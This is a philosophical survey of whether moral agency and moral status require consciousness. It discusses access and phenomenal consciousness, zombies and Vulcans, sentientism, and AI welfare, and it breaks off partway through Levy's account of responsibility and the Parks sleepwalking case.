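# What consciousness has to do with moral agency and with moral status

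## Moral agency, moral status and the kinds of consciousness

Moral philosophers distinguish between moral agents, which can do wrong, and beings with moral status, which others can wrong. An ordinary adult is both, while a newborn and a dog have moral status but are not moral agents. Anyone who burns one of the three with a cigarette for amusement wrongs the victim, even if no parent or owner ever finds out. But nobody seriously thinks that a newborn deserves blame for scratching its mother's eye, or a dog for biting the postman, even if the dog needs training. An adult who did either could deserve blame.

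Many philosophers think that a being must be conscious to have moral agency or moral status. They tend to have pleasure and suffering in mind when they discuss status, and moral emotions and empathy when they discuss agency. Most of these terms have more than one meaning, and whether the philosophers are right depends a good deal on which meaning is used.

### Moral agency

The term "moral agent" covers several features that normally occur together in adults. Haksar's encyclopedia entry *Moral agents* (1998) applies it to those who are accountable for at least some of their conduct, and who have moral duties and are therefore open to praise and blame. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025), which argues that a being with no experiences could be a moral agent, compares this use with others. For Gary Watson, moral agents can act competently in moral matters, are answerable to others,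 and are autonomous, which roughly means that they govern themselves by values and reasons they have reflected on and endorse. Nomy Arpaly writes about how much praise or blame a person deserves for an act, but does not define moral agency in general. Semler worries that a being could have some of these features without the others. If so, the claim that agency needs consciousness might be true of one feature and false of another.

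"Ought" seems to apply to small children even though desert does not. Haksar remarks that people tell a two-year-old that it ought not to kill, and may even punish it if that does some good, but they do not think the child deserves to suffer for what it did. Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, rules out such a case, since he takes it to be a conceptual truth that whatever is subject to moral standards is accountable under them. Perhaps the two views are compatible, because saying "you ought not" to a two-year-old may be mostly training that prepares the child to have duties later.

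On Semler's working definition, a moral agent can act for moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does. These are the two features that matter most for the question about consciousness. Acting for moral reasons requires much more than being able to act. Some minimal accounts of agency require only goal-directed behaviour, so they count even bacteria as agents. A toddler reaching for a biscuit is an agent in a fuller sense, but Semler says toddlers are not yet moral agents because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness. Doing what morality recommends is not enough either. If two people hand in a lost wallet, one because the shop has a camera and the other because the owner will be missing it, only the second acts for a moral reason. Philosophers use the term "reasons-responsiveness" for the capacity to recognise reasons and to change one's decisions when the reasons change,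 and several leading theories of responsibility are based on it.

"Responsible" has several senses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes moral responsibility from two others. Saying that a rich country has a responsibility to help a poor one states a duty. Saying that a person was responsible for an explosion may only identify the cause. Someone who flipped a switch with no reason to expect an explosion did cause it, but may well not be to blame. People are morally responsible for their conduct when their relation to it makes it proper for others to hold them to account. Much of holding people to account consists of what P. F. Strawson, in a 1962 paper, called the reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt. Within moral responsibility, Watson distinguishes attributability from accountability. A cruel remark can be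 attributable to a person because it reveals what the person values, even before anyone raises the question of accountability, which involves demands, sanctions and whether it is fair to impose them.

### Being an agent and being responsible for one act

Moral agents are not responsible for everything they do. Someone who treads on your foot because the bus braked has an excuse, since the act showed no ill will, but they are still answerable for what they do next. A toddler who stamps on your foot has what Watson, building on Strawson, calls an exemption, because nobody can reasonably demand better of a child that age. Unlike an excuse, which covers a single act, an exemption concerns whether someone has the capacity for moral agency at all.

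Consciousness might matter to the capacity for moral agency, to its exercise, or to both. Everyone would agree that a sleepwalker who does something terrible is still a moral agent, and the doubt is only about that act. If a robot had never had an experience, the doubt would cover everything it did. Semler points out that philosophers who play down the role of consciousness, such as Arpaly, are usually discussing single acts. They hold that people can deserve credit for an act without being aware of the reasons that made it right, but it does not follow that a being with no experiences could deserve credit for anything.

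The inference in the other direction is better. If every responsible act required a certain kind of consciousness, a being incapable of that kind could never be responsible for anything, and so could not be a moral agent. An argument about acts can therefore support what Semler calls the consciousness requirement, the claim that only beings with experiences can be moral agents, but refuting that argument does not refute the requirement.

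### Moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* spells this out in terms of reasons: there are moral reasons to treat the being in some ways and not in others, and these are reasons on its account, whatever happens to anyone else. If you scratch a neighbour's car, you wrong the neighbour and not the car. Kant thought of animals in a somewhat similar way. Cruelty to a dog was to be avoided because it might make people cruel to one another, which is a reason to be gentle with the dog but gives the dog itself no moral status. Beings that do have it are also known as moral patients. (Some writers keep that term for patients who are not agents too, but the wider use is commoner.)

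Moral theories differ on what the reasons are. For utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, a being with moral status is one whose pleasures, pains and other interests count towards that total. Other theories add that people owe the being certain treatment and wrong it if they withhold that treatment, which can be true even when withholding it would produce more total welfare.

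Some philosophers think moral status comes in degrees. They usually describe a highest degree, full moral status, which brings a very strong presumption against killing a being or experimenting on it, even to save several others. Some add strong reasons to help the being and to treat it fairly. At lower degrees, there might be a strong reason not to kill a dog but only a very weak one not to kill a fish. A fingernail has no moral status, so nobody needs to justify cutting it and throwing it away.

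Philosophers disagree about how degrees of moral status work. On a threshold view, every being that has the relevant capacity has the same status. On a scalar view, more of the capacity means more status. This has an unwelcome result: if the capacity were intelligence, more intelligent people would have a stronger right not to be killed. Newborns are a problem for nearly every view. People commonly give them full moral status, well above a dog's, but it is hard to name a capacity that newborns have and dogs lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no existing theory has fully met this challenge. Stronger reasons to save a being also don't necessarily mean that it has higher status, since there may be more reason to save a person from death than a rabbit simply because the person has more to lose.

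### Phenomenal consciousness, access consciousness and sentience

Block, in *Concepts of Consciousness*, a revised version of a 1995 paper, calls consciousness a mongrel concept because people use it to lump together several different things. One is phenomenal consciousness, which is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be in it. Block admits that he cannot define this without circularity and that one can only point to examples such as seeing, smelling and being in pain. Another is access consciousness. Information is access-conscious when it is broadcast for free use in reasoning and in the rational control of action, including speech.

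Block uses an everyday case to distinguish phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. You are deep in conversation, and at noon you realise that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. On Block's account, you were phenomenally conscious of the noise all along, but you became access conscious of it only at noon, when you could complain about the drill or get up and shut the window. A sceptic may doubt that you experienced the noise before you noticed it. Block grants that introspection does not have the last word, but he thinks the example at least shows that the two concepts are distinct.

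Block has to invent a case of access without experience. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they often guess correctly when an experimenter makes them guess what is there. Block imagines a patient who has learned to prompt these guesses at will, so that the knowledge that there is an X on the left comes to mind without any visual experience of an X. As far as anyone knows, no such patients exist, but the description seems to make sense, which is enough for Block because the point is about concepts.

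Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as a toothache. Seeing a square is also an experience, but it need not feel good or bad. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, notes that people also use "sentience" for consciousness in general, and sometimes for mere responsiveness to stimuli, with or without experience. Shepherd and Levy, in *Consciousness and Morality*, list two further kinds of consciousness that come up in ethics. Self-consciousness is the capacity to think of oneself as oneself. Creature consciousness is being awake, as opposed to asleep or knocked out.

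Semler takes it as obvious that moral agents need access consciousness, since a being that could not use its information in reasoning could hardly act for reasons. The argument over agency is about phenomenal consciousness. Few philosophers doubt that newborns and dogs have experiences. In a 2020 poll of philosophers, reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 84 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that at least some newborn babies are conscious, and 89 per cent said the same of cats (the poll did not ask about dogs). Block suggests that infants and dogs may feel pain without thinking about it.

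### Zombies and Vulcans

The kinds of consciousness nearly always occur together in real people, which makes it hard to tell which of them matters morally. Philosophers therefore imagine beings that have some kinds and lack others.

A philosophical zombie functions exactly as a human being does but has no experiences. It pulls its hand off a hot stove and screams but feels no pain. It has access consciousness but no phenomenal consciousness. In the philosophy of mind, zombies are usually exact physical copies of human beings, because philosophers use them to test whether physical facts are all the facts there are. Ethical arguments don't need an exact physical copy. Chalmers allows a copy that matches a human only in function or behaviour, or simply a non-conscious system as close to an ordinary human as possible.

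A philosophical Vulcan, which Chalmers named after the aliens in *Star Trek*, is conscious and rational but never feels anything as good or bad. It does not enjoy its dinner or lose its temper, so unlike a zombie, it does not behave exactly as a human does. Chalmers says it can still have projects, such as advancing science or helping those around it, which it pursues because it judges them important. No actual person is known to be like this. The nearest cases are partial, such as Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no pain and little or no fear or sadness, but has plenty of good feelings. Chalmers answers the objection that every experience feels at least slightly good or bad by arguing that many ordinary perceptions and thoughts seem neutral, and that if feelings can be positive or negative, there is presumably a neutral point in between.

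The zombie and the Vulcan are useful test cases because each lacks something that humans have. If a human has moral status and a zombie would not, experience must make the difference, since they have everything else in common. If a Vulcan would also have moral status, the experiences that count need not be pleasant or painful. The same questions apply to moral agency, and the answers may differ.

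Zombies are much more controversial than Vulcans. Some philosophers think zombies are inconceivable, meaning that careful reflection alone rules them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* describes several grounds for this view. Functionalists hold that being in pain, or in any other mental state, is having something inside that plays the right causal role between stimuli, other states and behaviour. A zombie has all these roles filled, so on this view it has the experiences too. Daniel Dennett adds that people who say they can imagine a zombie have not imagined it thoroughly enough. He takes consciousness to be a huge collection of informational capacities, so anyone who imagines a being with all of them has imagined a conscious being.

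Another doubt concerns how people talk about experience. A zombie standing over roasting coffee would say that it loves the smell, and physical causes alone would make it say so. Adding the experience of the smell would therefore apparently change nothing it said. But if experiences have no effect on what people think and say, it is hard to see how people could know about them or refer to them. Chalmers answers that people are directly acquainted with their experiences and need no causal link to know them.

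In the 2020 poll, 16 per cent of philosophers called zombies inconceivable. Another 37 per cent thought them conceivable but not metaphysically possible, meaning that no such being could exist even if the laws of nature were different, and 24 per cent thought them possible. This serious doubt about zombies matters less in ethics than one might expect. Semler's own example is a robot that need not duplicate a human being, and whose builders can give it all sorts of sophisticated capacities but not consciousness. The question is only whether the particular capacities that make something a moral agent bring experience with them, and a person can ask that without believing that zombies are possible.

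### Two sets of conditions and the traditional picture

We can expect moral status and moral agency to have different conditions because they concern different things. Moral status has to do with how things can go for a being. Chalmers finds it natural to say that a being has moral status if and only if things can be good or bad for it. Colic is bad for a newborn whether or not the newborn understands anything about morality. Moral agency has to do with how a being relates to reasons and to other people, such as whether it can see that a promise is a reason not to go home early, or whether it makes sense to resent it for breaking the promise.

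Pleasure and pain are the obvious experiences to ask about for moral status, though philosophers disagree about whether they are the right ones. For agency, the candidates include guilt and affective empathy, which is feeling something of what another person feels. It is less obvious that agency needs any feeling, since cognitive empathy, which is correctly working out what another person thinks or feels without having to share it, might be enough. Shepherd and Levy observe that writers on responsibility have often assumed that the relevant consciousness is access consciousness, whereas many people seem to base moral status on phenomenal consciousness. They leave open whether consciousness's links to agency and to status share a common basis. They would if, for instance, only someone who had been in pain could understand what is wrong with cruelty.

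On the traditional view, all moral agents have moral status, but not everything with moral status is a moral agent. An adult is a moral agent with moral status, a newborn or a dog has moral status only, and a stone has neither. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Haksar calls beings with moral status moral recipients and finds this view in utilitarianism, where every sentient being counts and animals are recipients without being agents. Kantians restrict moral status to persons, who are also the only agents. On both views every agent is a recipient, and Haksar says there seem to be no exceptions unless "moral agency" is used in a weak sense that includes robots and corporations. On the Kantian view, as Haksar explains it, these may perform actions in a functional sense, but they lack an inner life, which is one of the requirements for moral agency.

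## Which experiences moral status is said to require

Hardly anyone doubts that a being has moral status if it can suffer. The disagreement is about beings that cannot. Sentientists hold that they have no moral status, because nothing can be good or bad for them. Chalmers holds that a conscious being can have full moral status even if it never feels good or bad. A minority of philosophers go further and doubt that moral status requires any experience at all. (Some writers also use "sentientism" for the weaker claim that moral status requires experience of some kind.)

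### The case for sentience

Jeremy Bentham's question about animals in 1789 was "Can they suffer?" Peter Singer wrote in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a being has no interests at all unless it can suffer or enjoy things. DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, defends much the same view at more length. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A being has moral status only if moral agents have obligations about how to treat it, and have them for its own sake.
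2. Nobody can act for a being's sake unless it has interests.
3. A being has interests only if it can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences.
4. So only sentient beings have moral status.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, and premise 2 is hard to deny. A car needs oil, but nobody changes the oil for the car's sake. DeGrazia thinks plants are like cars in this respect, because they need water to survive but cannot care whether they survive. The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which DeGrazia supports by claiming that a being with no pleasant or unpleasant experiences cannot care about anything that happens to it.

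DeGrazia also argues that sentience is enough for moral status. Any sentient being has at least an interest in having good experiences, and it would be a kind of bigotry to give no weight to a being with interests. Shepherd and Levy report a further argument, from Guy Kahane, that suffering is bad in itself. Kahane says we can make no sense of the idea that your total state of experience could be exactly as it is during excruciating pain and yet not be bad, or even be enjoyable. He thinks the best explanation is that suffering is bad because of how it feels.

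DeGrazia uses "pleasant" and "unpleasant" broadly, to cover satisfaction, frustration and "any form of caring". On his account, a robot with no bodily sensations would be sentient if it minded getting a child to school late. This makes premise 3 easier to accept, but a Vulcan that works all its life to advance science also seems to care about science in some sense, although it feels nothing when an experiment fails. If that kind of caring is possible and is enough for interests, a being can have interests without ever feeling good or bad.

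### Vulcans and trolleys

Chalmers argues against sentientism with trolley problems. If a runaway trolley will kill either one conscious human or five zombies, he judges fairly strongly that you should save the human. His judgment is stronger still when there is only one zombie, which suggests that consciousness counts for something. He is much less sure whether to save one conscious chicken or a whole planet of zombies. In practice he would kill the chicken, partly because he might be wrong about zombies. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies over one chicken.

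If the five zombies are replaced with five Vulcans, Chalmers thinks it would clearly be wrong to kill them to save one human. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill even one Vulcan to shorten a drive by an hour. If the choice were between one human and one Vulcan, the human's prospect of a joyful life might be a reason to save the human. But killing the Vulcan would still be roughly as serious as killing a human, and far more serious than killing a chicken. If that is right, Vulcans have full moral status and sentientism is false.

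Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, defends sentientism against this argument. He warns that it is easy to imagine the wrong creature when trying to imagine a Vulcan. People with severe depression may feel very little pleasure, but they still have some capacity for it. A creature without bodily pleasure and pain could also still feel other pleasures. For example, a motorcyclist numbed by a powerful anaesthetic after a crash can feel pleased to have survived. A Vulcan could not feel even that. Smithies thinks it would also have no emotions or feelings of desire, because these are always partly pleasant or unpleasant.

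Smithies then argues that killing a Vulcan to save an hour's drive could be monstrous even if the Vulcan had no moral status. Destroying a rainforest or a great painting for the same gain would be monstrous, although these matter only because of what they do for beings with moral status. Chalmers replies that we can stipulate that the Vulcan's death affects nobody else, and that killing it still seems about as bad as killing a human, which the comparison with paintings can't explain. Smithies also offers another explanation, that people who imagine Vulcans may be confusing them with the humans they resemble.

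Chalmers doesn't want to rely on intuition alone, so he adds an argument about people whose pleasures and pains are all extremely faint. If these people matter about as much as anyone else, it is odd that the tiny further step from faint feelings to none should make an enormous moral difference. If they matter much less, then real people with a narrow emotional range presumably matter less than others do, a conclusion he calls monstrous.

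A sentientist can accept that people with faint feelings matter as much as anyone by saying that any capacity to feel good or bad is enough for full moral status. A tiny difference in feeling could then decide whether a being has that status. Chalmers has a similar problem. He finds it somewhat attractive to say that conscious thought gives a being full moral status, but then a few very faint conscious thoughts would give full status to a being otherwise just like a zombie. He could reply that the step from no consciousness to some is a difference in kind. A sentientist could say the same of the step from no feeling to some, so the argument doesn't seem to favour either side.

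### Aims without feelings

Vulcans have aims as well as experiences. A sentientist might therefore say that killing a Vulcan seems wrong only because of its aims. We can test this by imagining a Vulcan with no aims.

Smithies describes such a creature, the Blob. It drifts along the ocean floor and cannot move itself. It sees things and has simple thoughts, such as "That is red", but it does not care whether red things are there or whether it goes on existing. Smithies finds it highly implausible that anything could be good or bad for the Blob. Bringing it more red objects, for example, would not benefit it. Yet it is conscious and never feels good or bad, so it meets the definition of a Vulcan.

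Smithies challenges the claim that killing the Blob would harm it by taking away its consciousness. He compares falling into a permanent coma with spending the same years hearing one monotonous tune in your head and having no other experience, and he thinks neither is better than the other. People who dread becoming zombies, he suggests, dread losing particular experiences that they value, such as the pleasure of drinking wine or of thinking about philosophy. Their dread doesn't show that consciousness by itself is good for a creature that is indifferent to it.

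Chalmers is unsure about a blob that has only flashes of brightness, though he leans towards giving it partial moral status. If he had to exclude it, he would say that a being has moral status if it can consciously feel, think or act. A blob that thinks would then still count. This fallback seems reasonable, but in adopting it he would concede that the original case depended a good deal on the Vulcan's thoughts and projects.

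*Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020), a blog post inspired by a talk Chalmers gave, separates two questions that people in the debate tend to treat as one.

Whether anything in a Vulcan's life is good or bad for it is a separate question from whether the Vulcan matters. Perhaps its life contains nothing good or bad, but this lack is itself bad for it compared with the life it could have had. *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* holds that we would have strong moral reasons to give Vulcans the capacity to feel, if we could. This would explain why a being can matter even if its life has nothing good or bad in it. The explanation needs some limit, however, because we could presumably say the same of the Blob, and perhaps even of a zombie.

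In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, Lee (2025) also separates the question of what makes a life go better or worse from the question of what makes something able to have a good or bad life at all. Lee's answer to the second question is simply consciousness. It makes sense to ask whether a conscious being has a life worth living, but not whether a houseplant has one, or whether you are doing better than McDonald's. Consciousness need not itself be good for anyone. A conscious being whose welfare could only ever be zero would still have a level of welfare, unlike a houseplant.

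This gives the inclusive view a neat answer about the Blob, but if the Blob's welfare is always zero, nobody can benefit or harm it, and it is hard to see what anyone would owe it. Lee also points out that people stop having a welfare when they die, and that they lose the capacity for consciousness. But death ends a person's aims and relationships too, so we can't tell from death which of these losses matters.

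### Why exclude zombies?

If a Vulcan has moral status because of its aims, a zombie seems to qualify as well. On the usual functional account, a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action, and zombies have many such states. Chalmers is willing to grant that zombies have desires. He is open to the idea that desires are enough to give a zombie moral status, but his intuition that they are enough covers only conscious beings, and it does not explain why consciousness would make the difference.

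Smithies thinks that any good explanation of why zombies lack moral status will exclude Vulcans too. He assumes, as he takes Chalmers to do, that a being has moral status if and only if it has a welfare. He then argues as follows:

1. A being has a welfare only if it has desires or similar attitudes that give it justifying reasons to act.
2. Such attitudes give it reasons only by disposing it to feel pleasure in the thing desired.
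3. So a being has a welfare only if it can feel pleasure.

The first premise comes from Peter Railton's idea that what is good for you must be something you could find at least somewhat attractive. Smithies supports the second with a case from Warren Quinn. Radioman is disposed to turn on any radio that he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he gets no pleasure from turning radios on. His disposition seems to give him no reason to turn on a radio, and Smithies concludes that this is because he takes no pleasure in the thought of doing so.

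Radioman seems to show that being disposed to do something is not always a reason to do it, but it is less clear that pleasure is what is missing. Quinn thought that Radioman needed to see something good in turning on radios, and Vulcans do see something good in what they pursue. Smithies replies that a belief that something is good gives you a reason only if the belief is justified, and then it only passes on the reasons that justified it. Feeling pleased about something for its own sake, he argues, needs no further reason, so it can stop the regress. Chalmers answers that the same could be said of beliefs about mathematics, which nobody thinks must rest on pleasure. Perhaps some beliefs about value are justified without resting on anything else, or because they fit together.

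Chalmers also cites neuroscience research suggesting that separate brain systems produce wanting and liking, and that either can occur without the other. This supports the idea that a Vulcan could be motivated, but it doesn't settle whether a Vulcan's motives would give it reasons. Smithies denies that they would.

Luke Roelofs has proposed, as a compromise, that a being has moral status if it has conscious states that motivate it. These could include value judgments as well as feelings, so Vulcans may have moral status while the indifferent Blob does not. Chalmers thinks this view is much more tenable than ordinary sentientism but still too narrow. He imagines pure thinkers who have rich conscious thoughts about mathematics but no senses, feelings or motivation to act, and he is inclined to think that killing one would be a very serious wrong.

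### Welfare without experience

Whether a being without experiences could have a welfare depends partly on what makes any life go well. Hedonists say that only pleasure and pain matter to welfare, which would explain why welfare requires experience. But many philosophers reject hedonism because of Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you the experience of a wonderful life while nothing you seemed to do was real. If a real friendship is better for you than a perfect illusion of one, then your welfare depends on more than your experiences.

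The main alternatives to hedonism are desire theories, on which your life goes well when you get what you want, and objective list theories, on which certain things are good for you, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. Neither obviously requires experience. A zombie can want its daughter to pass an exam, and it gets what it wants if she passes. It can also achieve something, for example by working on a proof for twenty years and getting it right.

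Bradford (2023), in *Consciousness and Welfare Subjectivity*, argues that philosophers who insist that only conscious beings can have welfare lack a compelling rationale. If consciousness is not important to welfare in some systematic way, then requiring it is, in her word, "consciousist". The problem is hardest for people persuaded by the experience machine thought experiment. They think that some of the good things in life are not experiences, so they need to explain why only a being with experiences can have them.

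Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini apply this kind of reasoning to artificial systems. According to Veit's *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, they grant that large language models currently seem to lack phenomenal consciousness, but argue that these systems have well-being on both desire theories and objective list theories. Veit replies that we should still treat sentience as a requirement. One can also accept the reasoning but draw the opposite conclusion, that a theory of welfare may have left something out if it implies that a system that feels nothing is doing well.

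Chalmers suggests that consciousness enables knowledge, friendship and satisfied desires to have value for someone, since things are meaningful only to a conscious being. Smithies objects that this restates the claim instead of explaining it. Charles Siewert argues that a zombie could not get what Siewert himself wants, because when he wants the sun on his cheeks, he wants to feel it. In *Consciousness Ain’t All That*, Levy (2024) replies that the zombie would then have one hopeless desire among many, much as Levy has a hopeless desire to play football for Arsenal, and that people can live well without getting everything they want.

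Lee (2022), in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, argues that requiring consciousness for moral status is not a prejudice like favouring one's own species. Ignoring non-human animals is arbitrary because some of them clearly have interests, but nothing without consciousness clearly does. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the two cases are obviously parallel, but it won't persuade anyone who already thinks that a zombie's desires give it interests.

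Smithies gives the most complete of these explanations, because he explains both what zombies lack and why the lack matters. But anyone who accepts his explanation must also deny that Vulcans have moral status. It is harder to find a principled reason to include Vulcans and exclude zombies, as many people intuitively would.

### How far to trust the intuition

Much of the support for the view that moral status requires consciousness comes from imagining the loss of consciousness. Uriah Kriegel, adapting a thought experiment of Siewert's, imagines that God offers you a life of astonishing success on the condition that you will have no experiences from now on, though you will think and act as before. Kriegel says that the success would be worth nothing to him, and that he would not care whether he accepted the offer or was destroyed and replaced by a duplicate.

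Levy doubts that this intuition shows what is really valuable. As he understands the Greeks of Homer's time, they considered glory the greatest good a person could strive for, and they might have accepted God's offer for their own sakes. He admits that they may instead have valued consciousness highly and glory even more. Still, the example gives some reason to worry that Kriegel's reaction partly reflects his time and place.

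Levy also accuses defenders of consciousness of begging the question. He says they list features of conscious beings that seem to matter morally, but that access consciousness would supply too. Kriegel and Diane O'Leary appeal to privacy, since only you can have your experiences. Levy answers that his thoughts about giraffes are just as private, whether or not they feel like anything. Others point out that a conscious being has a point of view, but a system could have one just by combining information from many sources.

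He makes the same complaint about Bradford's example of a prisoner whose children are flourishing, as he wants, but who has no way of finding out. Bradford thinks the prisoner would be much better off if he were consciously aware of it. No doubt he would, but what he lacks is information. To test whether experience matters, we would have to compare two prisoners who both know that their children are flourishing, only one of whom feels anything.

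This is a fair test, and several arguments fail it. Kriegel's thought experiment passes, because God's offer takes away only experience and leaves access consciousness intact. That is presumably why Levy has to object to it on other grounds. He draws a correspondingly modest conclusion, allowing that phenomenal consciousness may be sufficient for moral status and may contribute to it, but doubting that it is necessary or contributes very much.

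He also thinks that consciousness cannot explain why humans matter more than mice. If every conscious being is inviolable, it is wrong for farmers to trap mice to protect grain. If richer experience brings higher status, humans might not rank highest, since a mantis shrimp has 12 to 16 kinds of light-detecting cell and humans have three. This is a problem for those who think consciousness alone determines how much a being matters. Someone who thinks consciousness is only required for having any moral status can appeal to other capacities to explain why humans matter more.

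François Kammerer's doubts come from illusionism, the theory that experience does not have the special felt properties it seems to have. According to Levy, Kammerer argues that materialists must accept at least a weak form of illusionism, and that it would then be impossible in principle to know how conscious different species are. Kammerer also argues that animal ethics can do without phenomenal consciousness if it is based on the satisfaction of desires. Frankish, himself an illusionist, rejects the ethical conclusion in *The ethical implications of illusionism* (2024). He argues that illusionism, properly understood, does not deny that consciousness exists and is compatible with consciousness having a role in grounding ethical value.

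Shepherd's *Non-human moral status* offers a simpler reason for doubt, which does not depend on illusionism. When people ask whether a zombie's life could have value, they usually think about what is valuable in their own minds and imagine it without the experience. But introspection shows them only the conscious part of their minds, so their failure to find value in the rest is weak evidence that there is none. Peter Carruthers makes the related point that people identify with their conscious desires, so they may wrongly conclude that frustrating an unconscious one does them no harm.

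The argument from ignorance gives no positive reason to think that unconscious minds matter, so Shepherd relies on cases for that. In one, someone wants to clear a field for a mediocre music festival, which would wipe out a creature that has no experiences but raises its young, forms relationships and carries out long-term plans. Shepherd leans towards thinking that the creature deserves protection, though wiping it out would be no worse than moving a rock if moral status required consciousness.

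Shepherd has defended a consciousness-based view in the past and still finds it attractive, but he denies that the requirement is secure enough to guide policy, where mistakes could be very harmful. Jonathan Birch, for instance, has proposed a precautionary rule that would extend animal protection law to an order of animals once there is good evidence of at least one credible indicator of sentience in one of its species. Shepherd would have regulators look for other morally relevant capacities too. He would have them do the same for clusters of lab-grown brain cells. Researchers have connected some of these clusters to a simulated game of *Pong* and reported signs of learning.

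A person could accept this advice and still think that consciousness is probably required. But caution can also do harm, because creatures that feel may sometimes lose out if regulators protect creatures that feel nothing. The case for caution therefore depends heavily on how likely it is that moral status does not require consciousness.

### A newborn, a fish, a Vulcan and a zombie

The three positions give these verdicts on whether each being has moral status:

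| | Sentience is required | Any phenomenal consciousness is enough | Phenomenal consciousness is not required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | Yes, because it can feel pain | Yes | Yes, but perhaps not full status |
| Fish | Yes, if it can feel good or bad | Yes, if it has any experiences | Yes, if it has feelings, and perhaps even if it has none |
| Vulcan | No | Yes | Yes, because it has aims |
| Zombie | No | Probably not, though Chalmers is unsure | Yes, if aims or achievements are enough |

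For fish, it may make little practical difference whether moral status requires sentience or only consciousness. Chalmers thinks that feeling good or bad is among the most primitive kinds of consciousness in evolution, so an animal that is conscious at all probably has such feelings. Dropping the consciousness requirement would make more difference. In a comment on insects and other arthropods, Levy notes that it is still reasonable to doubt that they have experiences, but less reasonable to doubt that they have other mental states that could give them moral standing.

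The newborn's status is least secure on some views that don't require phenomenal consciousness. Shepherd and Levy describe one that Levy has defended, in which the kind of moral status adults typically have depends on being able to make plans and care about how one's life goes. A newborn can't do that, so it would seem to have a lower status, even if its pain still counts.

No position in the table requires guilt, empathy or a grasp of right and wrong. A Vulcan could spend its life on mathematics without thinking of anyone else, and a zombie could have a long-term plan to rob a bank. Shepherd does describe an artificial helper with moral aims, which has no experiences but desperately wants to give certain people a better start in life. He thinks it would be wrong to obstruct the helper arbitrarily, because of the moral quality of its goals. Even in this example, moral goals are only one way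 to gain moral status.

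## Awareness and self-consciousness as conditions of responsibility

Neil Levy doubts that phenomenal consciousness matters much for moral status, but he thinks another kind of consciousness is essential to moral responsibility. In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) he defends the consciousness thesis, which says that you are morally responsible for an act only if you are conscious of some of the facts that give the act its moral significance. Suppose you put peanuts in a curry without knowing that your guest is allergic to them. You have harmed him, but on Levy's view you are not directly to blame.

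The thesis gives only a necessary condition for responsibility. Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy’s Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, explains that Levy thinks nobody ever deserves blame, because luck undermines responsibility. Levy expects it to be hard to persuade people of this view, and hopes the more modest thesis will at least stop some people from blaming others unjustly.

### What people have to be aware of

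Levy uses "consciousness" to mean having information available, whether or not having it feels like anything. You must be able to call the information to mind easily, in response to ordinary cues, and it must be influencing what you do or think at the time. This is almost the same as Block's access consciousness.

King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, discuss one of Levy's examples. A woman has forgotten that it is her wedding anniversary and has arranged to see friends. While dressing, she chooses a necklace because her husband gave it to her on their first anniversary, so the information is guiding her behaviour. But she has presumably seen her husband and the date several times that week without remembering the anniversary, so she can't easily call it to mind. Levy concludes that the information's influence on her choice of necklace doesn't make her responsible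 for forgetting.

Levy holds that people are responsible for an act only if they are aware, under a suitable description, of the features that make it good or bad as they understand the situation. Someone who knows he is pressing a button, but not that it sets off a bomb, doesn't meet this condition. Levy doesn't require people to be aware of everything that moves them, since nobody could manage that.

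Levy also thinks that responsibility does not require consciousness to start our movements. Many people read Benjamin Libet's experiments on the timing of conscious intentions as evidence that consciousness comes too late to start them. Levy disputes this reading, but he thinks we could still be responsible for our acts even if it were right, as long as thinking about the reasons for and against an act can affect whether we perform it.

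### Why awareness is supposed to matter

Levy's argument relies on global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the mind has many specialised systems, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to a wide range of them at once. King and Carruthers, who also accept the theory, mention systems for planning, decision-making, speech, long-term memory and emotional reactions. For example, if you notice that a child is about to run into the road, you can brake, shout, feel frightened and remember it afterwards.

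For Levy, the important effect is integration, meaning that broadcast information can be checked against anything else the person believes, values or intends. People can do surprisingly complicated things without this integration if they have practised them enough. In one published case, a woman who had taken the sleeping drug zolpidem got out of bed, logged on to her email and sent three messages in six minutes, inviting friends to dinner and drinks the next day. She remembered none of this afterwards.

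Levy thinks that people in such states follow action scripts, which are chains of movements so well practised that each one triggers the next, as when an experienced driver changes gear. A script can respond to some cues, such as a bend in the road, but only to those that practice has built into it. The woman could find the send button, but the lack of food in the house would presumably not have stopped her.

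Levy then argues that the two main kinds of theory of responsibility both require integration, although many of their supporters deny it. Real-self theorists hold that you are responsible for an act if it expresses who you are, particularly what you value. Levy says this has to mean your values as a whole. An impulse doesn't express them if it was never checked against the other attitudes that might have stopped it.

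Control theorists hold that you are responsible if you had the right kind of control over what you did. On John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential version, you must act from a process that lets you recognise reasons, including moral ones, in a regular and understandable pattern. An automatic script that would stop only for a few familiar cues is not regular enough. People who are wide awake can also fail to respond to a particular fact, because nobody can treat a fact as a reason without being aware of it.

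### The Parks case

Levy's main example of someone acting without awareness is Kenneth Parks, a 23-year-old Canadian. In the early hours of 24 May 1987, Parks drove 23 kilometres to his in-laws' house, killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station and said that he had just killed two people. Apparently he noticed only then that his hands were badly wounded.

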